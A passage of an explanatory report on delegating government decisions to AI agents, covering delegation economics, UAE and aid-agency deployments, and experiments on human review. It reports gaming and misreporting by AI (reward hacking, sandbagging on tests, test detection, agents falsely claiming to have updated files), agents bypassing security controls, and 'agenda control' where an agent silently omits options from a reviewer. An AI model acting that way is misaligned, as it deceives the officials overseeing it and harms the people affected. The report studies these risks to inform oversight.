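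In their framework, when a task fails a check, the system may automatically hand it to another agent if its effects can be undone. If the task is critical and irreversible, the system must stop or call a person. For example, the flood agent could retry a failed population query by itself, but would have to stop if a batch of payments went to the wrong accounts.

Monitoring an agent's work as it proceeds costs more than checking only the final result, but Tomašev and colleagues consider it essential when tasks are long or critical. For high-consequence tasks, the cost of close monitoring may make a human cheaper. A short, simple task may not be worth the effort of writing a specification and checking the result. An agent may therefore save the most on work between these extremes.

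More checking can still be worth the money. If the agency in the illustration spent 0.6 million on checks instead of 0.3 million, and this cut the chance of a mismatch from 2% to 1%, its gain would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 million. If the extra checks caught only wrong dates and missing files, a mismatch would be as likely as before, and the reduction in factual errors would have to justify the expense by itself.

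A good record might also justify lighter checks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents more freedom as they build up a history of reliable work, but warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by taking only easy, low-risk tasks. A record can also mislead when the agent isn't trying to inflate it, since an agent that has handled fifty ordinary river floods without error may have no experience of a dam failure.

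### How well anyone can know the agent's aims

The chance of a mismatch is the hardest figure in the condition to estimate. The most common kind of mismatch probably involves no hidden motive. Tomašev and colleagues describe reward misspecification, in which designers give a system an incomplete objective, and reward hacking, in which the system scores well on its objective while defeating the designers' purpose. If the flood agency rewards an agent for the number of households paid per day, the agent may favour towns, where people already have bank accounts and are easy to reach.

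An agency could look for such behaviour in trials, but it would need many of them. If it runs 100 independent trials and finds no mismatch, the true rate could still be almost 3% (at 95% confidence), which is above the 2.8% at which delegation breaks even in the illustration. Ruling out a rate above 2% would take about 150 trials without a mismatch.

Trials also help only if the agent behaves the same way in real use. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which advanced language models detected that they were being tested, or deliberately underperformed on tests.

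The companies that build AI models have more evidence than a disaster agency could collect about whether the models might pursue unintended aims, but not enough to settle the question. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It also lists reasons for doubt, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts.

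In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low as of July 2026. But METR based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

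Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication process.

Catastrophic harm is far more extreme than a preference for paying towns first, so the review can't be used to estimate a mismatch rate for flood relief. Its reasoning still matters for the condition. An agency delegates because an agent is capable, and more capable agents should make fewer factual errors. But if limited capability is also the main reason to expect little harm from misalignment, that reason weakens as agents improve, so the agency can't assume that the mismatch term will shrink along with the error rate.

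### Inputs that far-reaching decisions lack

An office that settles thousands of similar benefit claims can measure most of the terms in the condition, but an agency making far-reaching decisions often has too few cases. The agency would need about 700 decisions by staff and 700 by the agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 6%, at the usual 5% significance level. A fund that makes ten such decisions a year would take about 70 years to collect either set.

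Replaying old floods would add cases, if the agency knows what the right decision would have been. Agencies could also pool their results across countries. But an error rate from the well-measured Jamuna may not hold for a river in South Sudan with few gauges, and pooling would hide any such difference.

Slow feedback adds to the problem. If mistakes take three years to discover, the same fund will have made about thirty more decisions before it learns that the first was wrong. By then it may also have replaced the agent's underlying model, so the old error rate would apply to a system no longer in use.

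The harm per error is uncertain because people disagree about what to count. If the agency in the illustration puts it at 35 million instead of 50 million, delegation avoids only 1.4 million of harm and no longer covers its costs of 1.5 million. Both figures could come from the same facts if, for example, the higher one includes the long-term effects of children missing school and the lower one counts only damaged property. A mismatch is equally hard to define when the town and the rural district want different things, because the theory is about one principal with one set of aims, while a director acts for people who disagree.

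The condition also leaves out the value of waiting, which is higher when a decision is irreversible. Suppose clearing a block of forest would earn farmers 5 million, and the resulting loss of species would be worth either 2 million or 6 million, with equal probability. Clearing it now gains 1 million on average. A one-year survey could show which figure is right, but the delay would cost the farmers 0.5 million if the clearing then went ahead. Waiting gains 1.25 million on average, because the ministry would clear the forest only if the loss was 2 million. An agent that compared only clearing now with never clearing would recommend clearing now, even though all its estimates were correct.

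An agency can still use the condition to find out which disagreements matter. If delegation is expected to be worthwhile at every plausible mismatch rate and measure of harm, the exact figures matter less. If it is worthwhile at a mismatch rate of 2% but not at 4%, as in the illustration, and no one can tell these rates apart, the calculation does not support delegating.

### Who bears the loss

Even with reliable figures, an expected gain may not show who bears the losses. Suppose an agency makes one relief decision a year for each of 17 districts and gets one wrong each year, an error rate of about 6%. If the errors fall at random, each district suffers one about every 17 years. If an AI agent relies on a map that undercounts one district, that district may suffer the error every year. The error rate is the same in both cases, so the condition does not distinguish between them.

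As with the Amazon embargoes, an agency that counts only its own costs will misjudge whether to delegate the decision, because the harm from a mistake falls on the families who receive no money.

Defenders of expected value can reply that this is a fault in the figures, not the method. An agency can count everyone's losses and give more weight to those of the poor. If delegation gains a town $3 million and costs a rural district $2.5 million, the unweighted total is a gain of $0.5 million. Counting each dollar the rural district loses twice turns that into a loss of $2 million. The agency could also refuse any arrangement that costs one district more than $1 million, whatever the total.

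This reply is arithmetically sound, but someone has to choose the weight or the limit. Doubling the rural losses is a judgement about fairness, which nobody can confirm from records of past floods. If the agency sets the weight in advance, residents can at least dispute it before the flood.

Some economists would accept the plain total because the town could compensate the rural district and still be 0.5 million better off. But compensation helps the district only if it receives the money. The agency would have to notice the loss, trace it to the agent's decision and find 2.5 million to cover it, possibly years after the flood.

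## Whether decision-makers choose to delegate

An agency can estimate whether delegating a decision is likely to be worthwhile, but officials may also delegate because their superiors reward it, they are short of time, or they want to avoid blame. So far, governments have mostly given AI agents routine work on individual cases. In experiments, people have handed a moral choice to an AI more readily than to another person, although most still made the choice themselves.

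### What the UAE is handing over

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has one of the most ambitious plans. In April 2026 its government announced that it would move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, described the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the state news agency WAM's report *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026). He also said the government would assess ministers and directors general on how well and how fast they adopted the technology.

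Officials also have other incentives to delegate. WAM's *Al Gergawi* (2026) reports that the UAE government links training in agentic AI to promotions and appointments. Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services* reports that the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court aim to convert 75% of their work to agentic AI, and that each has announced an award for the best agents. These officials have a personal reason to delegate even if the agent makes more mistakes than their staff. The condition for when delegation is worthwhile does not account for the effect on the delegating official's career.

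In November 2026 the Cabinet approved a strategy for the plan and a platform called FedAI, on which federal bodies can build, run and share agents. The strategy aims to halve the time that government operations take and to improve the quality and accuracy of their results by 90%, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). In May, the minister in charge had announced a target of making complex decisions ten times as fast, a 90% cut in time. The two targets cover somewhat different work, but halving the time is far easier. The accuracy target is harder to interpret, because a service that is already right 80% of the time can't become 90% more accurate. The government may want 90% fewer errors.

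The UAE's first four federal agents, launched in May 2026, have more modest tasks than the announcements suggested. They work on procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. According to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026), the tax agent is meant to improve data checks, and the customer-service agent finds information for staff who answer the public. Both sound like decision support, though the government calls them agents.

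Some of the emirates, which run their own administrations, let software do more on its own. Abu Dhabi automatically renews certain licences and medical appointments before people ask. In Ajman, an assistant can arrange the renewal of a shop's tenancy contract and then renew its trade licence. Dubai's electricity and water authority has converted 16 of its 21 services, according to WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026). Thirteen of those rely on a framework for matching payments to accounts.

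If the federal government counts services in the same way, it could reach 50% without delegating any far-reaching decision. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, says in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that the target is achievable if it includes services that AI only assists, especially simple, widely used ones. He expects problems of trust and accountability to hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

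The next large step is Mira, an assistant that will let people request government services in their own words from March 2027. It will focus first on work permits, passports, health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). Under the UAE's design guide for such services, developers should get the customer's approval before an agent acts, pass exceptional cases to an employee and let the customer object, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026). These safeguards suit a passport renewal, but no single customer could approve a decision about which districts get flood relief.

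The UAE has so far described its policy-level agents as advisers. In September 2026 the Cabinet approved a system of 32 AI advisers that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of proposals and make recommendations to ministers, as well as an AI-supported system for issuing Cabinet decisions (WAM, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages*, 2026). Mohammed Alketbi, a specialist in a national training programme, expects agents to help carry out and monitor decisions too, but says they would not replace ministers' judgement or accountability (WAM, *Emirati experts*, 2026).

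Examples of agents running environmental or health policy are hard to find anywhere. Abu Dhabi's use of agents for medical appointments is administrative. The UAE's federal government is still drafting a law on AI in health care that will cover licensing, liability and patients' rights, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026). Albania's "AI minister", Diella, works on public procurement.

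### Aid agencies and the role of staff

Aid agencies describe a more cautious approach. Magan Naidoo, the World Food Programme's chief data officer, calls it "human augmentation, not human replacement" in Mukherjee (2026), *AI is an accelerator, not replacement for humans*. In his clearest example, AI drafts press releases in minutes, and staff then review and approve them. Similarly, when the agency uses HungerMap, staff choose which communities to help.

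The agency also uses AI to find duplicate records by comparing photographs of people registered for aid. Naidoo says that human teams spend an immense amount of time on this work and still make errors, so AI could well be an improvement. But if the agency wrongly treated two people as one, somebody could lose a food ration. Who confirms these matches therefore matters much more than who approves a press release.

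The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, has built a legal assistant that helps lawyers and legal officers work out which rights a refugee has under a particular country's laws, according to a July 2026 AFP report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The lawyer still has to build the case, so the tool only supports decisions, but that doesn't mean UNHCR requires staff to make the decisions in other parts of its work. The International Rescue Committee (IRC), which helps people in wars and disasters, uses AI in 20 projects, according to its page *How the IRC is using AI to reach more people in crisis*. The number of projects doesn't show how much its staff delegate to AI.

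The World Food Programme is preparing to test a truck that a person can steer from a control room through areas too dangerous for drivers. Armin Wedler, who coordinates the project at the German Aerospace Center, told AFP that full autonomy would be possible but that a human must stay in the loop. He argues that no autonomous system could safely handle a crowd of desperately hungry people surrounding an aid truck. His objection is about driving, so an agency could accept it and still let an AI agent decide where the truck should go.

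Budget pressure may weaken this caution. Naidoo puts the World Food Programme's needs for 2026 at 13 billion dollars to help 110 million people, and a lack of money has already forced it to cut some rations. He also says that only about 3.5% of humanitarian staff have expert knowledge of AI, and that some try out tools without their organisation's safeguards, which people in the field call "shadow AI". An agency can therefore require that staff make the decisions while some of them rely on systems it has never tested.

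### Asking a chatbot without delegating

Government officials also consult chatbots without anyone deciding to delegate. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, is the clearest example in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a study by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group based in Germany and Switzerland. He told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often uses chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot rough ideas, asks it to organise them and add two or three more, thinks about the answer and repeats the process four or five times.

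When AlgorithmWatch asked for the prompts that Wildberger had written as minister, his ministry answered that he had not used AI chatbots in that role. The ministry may distinguish the minister's own thinking from official business. But his own thinking can easily shape official business, and the official files would then show no sign that a chatbot had contributed.

In Britain, more than 6,000 officials were using the government's chatbot, Redbox, in the summer of 2025. They sent it about 30,000 messages a week, roughly five each. The government wound Redbox down that autumn, partly because many departments could use Microsoft's Copilot Chat for free. These figures indicate how common such tools had become but don't cover what officials asked. New Scientist obtained seven questions that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT, including why small businesses were slow to adopt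 AI. The government rejected broader requests as "vexatious".

AlgorithmWatch also tested how chatbots respond to prompts that officials might write. One prompt asked which policy the evidence most strongly supported and said the answer was for a particular politician. When the researchers replaced a politician from the centre-left party with one from the centre-right, the chatbot reversed its answer, although the prompt repeatedly asked for an evidence-based assessment. Similar changes had no such effect in other tests, and AlgorithmWatch did not measure how often reversals occur. But some guidance encourages officials to tell the chatbot whom they are briefing, so a minister could receive an apparently neutral summary that leans towards views the chatbot associates with that minister.

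The most far-reaching suspected case of delegation to AI is the set of tariffs the US government announced in April 2025, but it can't be proved. Observers worked out a formula that would produce the tariff figures, and several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. Officials might have copied it from a chatbot, but it is simple enough that they could have thought of it themselves.

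In all these cases the official still makes the decision, so rules that apply only to formal delegation would not cover them. For example, even if the flood agency forbade its agent to rank districts, an analyst in a hurry could still ask a chatbot which district should come first.

### What officials say they would delegate

In *Why Do Civil Servants Delegate Empathic Engagement with Clients to Artificial Intelligence*, König and Weißmüller (2025) tested how willing 300 serving German civil servants were to let AI handle conversations with clients that usually call for empathy. They used a discrete choice experiment, in which people respond to a series of invented options and researchers infer from their choices how much each feature matters. The features included how much work the AI would save, the AI's characteristics and what was normal in the organisation. The experiment produced 3,000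 observations.

In König and Weißmüller's study, the AI's ability to serve clients well clearly mattered most to officials' willingness to delegate. Efficiency and the organisation's norms had smaller effects. They conclude that this willingness has more to do with public service than with making officials' own work easier.

That is encouraging, but the experiment gave officials information they often lack at work. Participants could compare features on a page, while a caseworker may know little about whether a new system serves clients well. A survey also can't easily recreate a real backlog. Someone with forty people waiting might care more about the hours saved than they would in a survey about an imaginary office.

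Hemesath, Hornung and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Considerations and Self-Interest in Bureaucrats’ Preferences for the use of AI*, are testing whether self-interest shapes the preferences of German and Swiss municipal officials. One experiment examines whether officials would reject efficiency gains that eliminate jobs, and whether a heavy workload makes them accept less human accountability. The other tests whether officials prefer to delegate when a decision could have serious consequences and provoke a public backlash. The researchers predict that they will, because an opaque system makes it harder to assign blame, but they were still collecting responses in April 2026.

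If this proves correct, officials would be most eager to delegate the decisions where a mistake does the most harm. The flood agency's director, for example, would happily approve an easy payment personally, but would want a decision to leave a town without help to be attributed to the agent.

### Handing over a moral choice

The best evidence on responsibility comes from students and the general public. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, asked people to choose between two real donations: $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria, or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The first donation would go ahead unless the participant switched. Both could save lives and neither was clearly right. A health ministry faces a similar choice when it must decide whom to test.

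Hüholt and Szech let each participant delegate the decision before choosing. They randomly offered some people the choice of an AI and others the choice that another participant had made. They didn't tell participants how good either was at such decisions, and anyone who delegated would never learn the outcome. In the first study, with 800 people, mostly students, they paid out one donation in ten. The second study repeated the test with 4,843 members of the German and US public, and the donation was hypothetical for some of them.

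| Participants and type of decision | Delegated when offered an AI | Delegated when offered a person |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly students, real donations | 17% | 6.75% |
| Public, all decisions | 27.8% | 18.3% |
| Public, real donations | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| Public, hypothetical donations | 25.9% | 20.7% |

In every comparison, people delegated more often to an AI than to a human, but at least 70% of each group kept the decision themselves. Real consequences widened the gap in delegation rates from about 5 percentage points to about 14. Surveys that ask people to imagine a decision may therefore understate how readily they would give a real one to an AI.

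People also delegated more often when they found the decision difficult. In the first study, 9.8% of those who found it very easy delegated it, compared with 23.7% of those who found it very difficult. Participants rated the difficulty themselves after choosing, so this doesn't prove that difficulty caused the delegation. Hüholt and Szech had also expected people to delegate more when the choice was about harm. They asked half of the first group which donation to destroy instead of which to make, but this made no significant difference.

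People gave different reasons for delegating to the AI than for delegating to a person. Among those who delegated to the AI, 44% said it would decide better and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, only 4% expected a better decision and 44% wanted to hand over responsibility. Both groups were small, with about 68 people delegating to the AI and 27 to a person.

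Hüholt and Szech suspect that some people convinced themselves that the AI was capable because this gave them a respectable reason to avoid the choice. In the second study, people who could delegate a real decision to the AI rated its abilities at 2.81 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.63 for those whose decision was hypothetical. Among people who could delegate only to another person, the average was 2.47 whether the decision was real or hypothetical. Participants were randomly assigned to real or hypothetical decisions, so the groups should have held similar views of AI beforehand. The difference supports the explanation, but it is small, and even the highest average was below the midpoint of the scale.

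People who delegated also felt less responsible, by about 0.76 points on a five-point scale, and the difference was somewhat larger when they delegated to an AI. Delegating may make people feel less responsible, or people who already feel little responsibility may delegate more readily.

A director might behave differently for several reasons. The human alternative in these studies was a stranger with no special knowledge, whereas the flood agency has analysts who know the river. The participants also never faced anyone harmed by the outcome. Hüholt and Szech cite mixed evidence on whether officials would be more willing to delegate. In one experiment, people punished a decision-maker less for a bad result if the decision had been delegated to a machine rather than a person, which would encourage officials to use an agent. In another, about an imaginary decision on layoffs, people acting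 for others, as officials nearly always do, were less inclined to delegate to AI than people acting for themselves.

### Delegating when a group has to cooperate

Some far-reaching decisions depend on several parties, each tempted to let the others contribute. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a game played by 460 online participants in 115 groups of four. Each player starts with 40 tokens, and the group must pay 80 tokens into a shared account over ten rounds. If the group succeeds, the players keep their remaining tokens. If it falls short, they have a 50% chance of losing them all.

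If each player pays 20 tokens, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each has an even chance of keeping 40, which is also worth 20 on average. The worst result is to narrowly miss the target of 80. A group that pays 78 has 82 left but only an even chance of keeping them, so it can expect 41 on average instead of the 80 it would have kept by paying two more.

Terrucha and colleagues had some groups play for themselves and others program agents to play for them. Players could make their agent's payments depend on the others' earlier payments and the amount in the account, but couldn't change the program during a game. After the first game, the groups learned that they would play again and could revise their programs. The researchers also varied the possible payments per round, offering either three amounts (0, 2 or 4 tokens) or five (0 to 4).

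With three amounts, groups that delegated paid in significantly more, averaging about 92 tokens in the first game and almost exactly 80 in the second. However, they did not reach the target significantly more often, because the totals varied widely, with some groups paying too much and others just missing the target. With five amounts, delegation didn't significantly raise the total. Groups that played for themselves succeeded 91% of the time in both games, significantly more often than groups with agents.

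People who delegated also contributed something in more rounds, whichever amounts were available, but contributions were less equal within their groups. A player without an agent could notice in round nine that the account was four tokens short and make up the difference, while an agent could do so only if its owner had anticipated that situation.

An earlier experiment gave a more favourable result. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, by Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, found that delegation made people more cooperative, possibly because they had to commit themselves before seeing anyone else behave selfishly. Participants nevertheless expected the agents to contribute less than people would. The 2021 preprint, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, gives the risk of losing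 everything as 90%. Contributing nothing was therefore much riskier than at 50%, which may explain part of the difference in results.

Tom Lenaerts, who worked on both experiments, relates the newer result to climate policy and pandemics in an article from his university, VUB. He argues that delegation works only if people keep thinking about how they design and configure their agents. His argument follows from the game, but the agents in it were simple programs with a few settings. A routing agent could notice a shortfall and change its plan, which would help with near misses. This flexibility would also weaken the commitment, because an agent that can raise its payment late in the game can also cut it when others pay too little.

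Terrucha and colleagues assigned some participants to use agents, so their study provides little evidence about whether people want to delegate. It does show how behaviour can change once an organisation has made that choice for its staff, as the UAE's government is doing.

### Officials, students and the public

König and Weißmüller's is the only completed experiment with officials as participants, and it dealt with individual clients. Hüholt and Szech studied students and members of the public, who each made a single donation. The game comes closest to a policy-level decision because one total determines what happens to everyone in the group. But its players risked only their own tokens, whereas the flood agency's director spends public money on people who have no say in the choice.

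None of these experiments varied how much time people had, so the case that deadlines increase delegation still rests on what agencies and officials report about their work. The evidence on how accuracy affects delegation is also indirect. German civil servants preferred an AI that would serve clients well, and many students who delegated expected a better decision, but neither group could examine a record of the system's past errors. Other research has found that people can avoid algorithms that outperform humans, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. Fewer officials might therefore delegate than a system's accuracy would justify, even if it had a good record, though nearly all of them could delegate without seeing any record if a minister ordered it.

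The UAE's Cabinet could provide evidence that these experiments can't, because its 32 AI advisers make recommendations on real policies to the people who decide them. If the government kept records of the ministers' first views, the recommendations and the final decisions, researchers could see how often ministers changed their minds after reading the advice. They would still need to find out whether the ministers were right to do so.

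## What a human reviewer catches and misses

Governments usually respond to worries about delegation by adding human review, in which an official checks what a system proposes and can approve, change or stop it. In the flood agency, the director signs or refuses the agent's proposal. This review helps only if the director stops enough bad proposals without spoiling too many good ones.

Let e be the agent's error rate, c the share of its wrong proposals that the reviewer corrects, and r the share of its sound proposals that the reviewer replaces with something worse. After review,

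error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)r

Suppose the agent errs in 6% of its proposals. A director who corrects half of those errors but spoils 5% of the sound proposals raises the error rate to 7.7%. To improve on the agent, the director would have to spoil fewer than about 3.2%. If the agent errs only 2% of the time, the limit falls to about 1%, so a director can make fewer mistaken overrides when the agent is better. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but a director who catches only the rare disaster may still be worth having.

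### Trusting too much, too little or selectively

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead a director to send money to the wrong district because the agent listed it, or to ignore a rising river because the agent sent no alert.

Algorithm aversion, where people wrongly reject a system's output, can do as much harm as trusting the system too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that result.

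Selective adherence means following advice when it fits a stereotype and questioning it when it doesn't. A director who thinks the upstream district is badly run might challenge a high ranking for it but accept a low one without checking it.

### What reviewers did in experiments

In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022), people in the Netherlands acted as members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10, which supposedly predicted performance with 95% accuracy. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the score and others that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which source to believe.

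| Participants | Let the lowest-scoring teacher go when an algorithm gave the score | Did so when consultants gave the score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants, and the small differences among citizens could easily be due to chance. Automation bias would have made people follow the algorithm more often. The civil servants took part a few weeks after the childcare benefits scandal had brought down the Dutch government, and a third of them mentioned it when asked for an example of a public algorithm. Among the 498 civil servants who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was smaller and not significant.

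To test for selective adherence, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave the lowest-scoring teacher a typical Dutch surname for some participants and a Moroccan one for others. Among citizens of Dutch descent, 12.3% let the teacher go when the name was Moroccan and 8.6% when it was Dutch. This difference was only just significant on a one-sided test, and it didn't depend significantly on whether the score came from an algorithm. The pattern reversed among civil servants, with 5.0% letting the teacher go when the name was Moroccan and 8.3% when it was Dutch.

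Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal probably made civil servants more alert to discrimination. But the civil servants may also have wanted to appear unbiased, especially as the invitation came from a panel linked to the government. The study can't separate these explanations or show how long any increase in alertness would last.

The study also can't show that participants reviewed the advice well. More than three quarters of every group sided with the written evaluation, but if the score really was 95% accurate, many may have been wrong to do so.

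Kahn and colleagues could measure mistakes directly because their questions had right answers. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After answering, participants usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had attended university and taken the same test.

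In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer because of the advice 3.9% of the time, and the public did so 9.0% of the time. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, knowledge of AI and skill at the task.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of these rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. These figures probably exaggerate aversion, because the analysis counts anyone who kept their first answer as having rejected the advice, and it seems to include rounds in which that answer already agreed with the AI. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four ninths of the rounds, there should have been about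 524 easier rounds with advice, and the analysis covers 516, nearly all of them.

Military training may explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but the study doesn't test this. Familiarity with AI may also have played a part, since the cadets took the test in 2025 and the public took it in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI familiar to most people. The cadets did seem to show better judgement in one respect, changing their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. This information made almost no difference to the public.

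In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether human reviewers stop discrimination. They recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of real people and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. They earned more if the person they chose did well at adding numbers or repaid more of a loan. Some decided alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

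The professionals followed the generic AI and the fair AI equally often, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because people also overrode it to suit their own preferences. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

The researchers had told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, so ignorance of that risk can't explain the result. Participants were paid for picking good performers, and in later interviews they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's account of the work, concludes that reviewers need clear guidelines on when to override an AI, and data on their own performance and possible biases.

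The results of these studies differ partly because the reviewers worked under different conditions. The Dutch participants had a second opinion in front of them and no experience with the score. Older research on automation bias mostly concerns pilots and medical staff, who use reliable systems every day. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate. The flood agency's director might therefore examine the first proposal closely and barely read the fiftieth, a change that a one-off survey can't detect.

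### Green's case against relying on review

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that research supports none of these approaches. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Discretion helps only if people know when to use it. The documents that require "meaningful" involvement never define the term.

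Much of Green's evidence comes from police and courts. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. American judges, by contrast, had full authority to disagree with algorithms and often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which put more people in jail before trial. Their decisions also added bias, because they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

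Explanations don't reliably help either. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which seeing how a model worked made people worse at spotting its errors.

Green argues that requiring human review does harm if the review doesn't work, because it gives officials and the public a false sense of security about tools they might otherwise reject. It also shifts blame from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

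People do sometimes review a machine well. Green mentions a study of the Allegheny child welfare score in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and the cadets resisted most of the wrong advice they received. But an agency can't assume that its own staff will do the same. Green's argument also covers people who reject good advice, so the lack of automation bias in the Dutch experiments doesn't refute it.

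### What agents add

A school board member who reviews a score has one number to question, but a routing agent may take 30 steps before it proposes a payment. A director with 10 minutes to review them would have 20 seconds for each. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can properly examine them. Users who must keep approving steps develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve.

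Their larger claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer", because someone who mostly approves an agent's work gets less practice at doing it and so becomes worse at noticing when it is wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, since the operator has to step in when the task is hardest but is least prepared for it. Training could make the problem worse if developers treat approvals as a sign of success, because an agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed proposals that tired reviewers accept.

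One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act partway through a plan. They partly agree with a second objection, that better logs and explanations will solve the problem, but point out that a tired reviewer may not read an explanation and that the explanation may be wrong.

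Mitchell and colleagues rely on existing research, not a new experiment. Much of the evidence on agents comes from programmers, including their own accounts of boredom. The evidence for lasting mental decline is early and includes a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a chatbot. None of this shows how quickly a relief official would lose the ability to rank districts. The argument about time needs less evidence, because a director can't check thirty steps in ten minutes even at full attention.

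A reviewer may also receive a false account of the work. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which agents handled a task in ways their users hadn't expected, and found 6,623. In about 10% of these cases, the agent had misreported its actions, for instance by claiming to have updated a file it hadn't changed. In another 11.5%, it had departed from the expected course of work, such as a plan the user had approved.

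Seventy-three experienced users then rated these kinds of failure. The categories they rated most serious also tended to be those they rated hardest to notice (a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and noticeability). Examples included bypassing security controls and taking consequential actions without asking. Most of the posts came from communities that discuss coding, only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and the ratings measure only how noticeable a failure seemed. People can't report failures they never noticed, so the posts may well understate the hidden ones.

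Even an honest and accurate proposal can mislead a reviewer by leaving something out. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux call this "agenda control", where an AI system shapes which options reach the people who decide. They distinguish it from removing people from a decision and from giving AI systems a vote. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux explains that people wouldn't know about the options the AI had excluded.

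Suppose the flood agent finds two sound forecasts. One shows most of the water around the town, and the other shows it in the rural district upstream. The agent bases its proposal only on the first because it is three hours newer. The director receives a list of five districts, with the town at the top and the rural district missing. The boundaries match the official map, the population figures match their source, and the payments add up to 2 million dollars. The director approves the list and never learns that the agent dropped a forecast that would have put the rural district first.

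Automation bias isn't needed to explain this approval, because a director who distrusted the agent and checked every figure would have signed too. The Dutch participants could reject the score because the personnel officer's evaluation was next to it, but the director has nothing to compare the list with.

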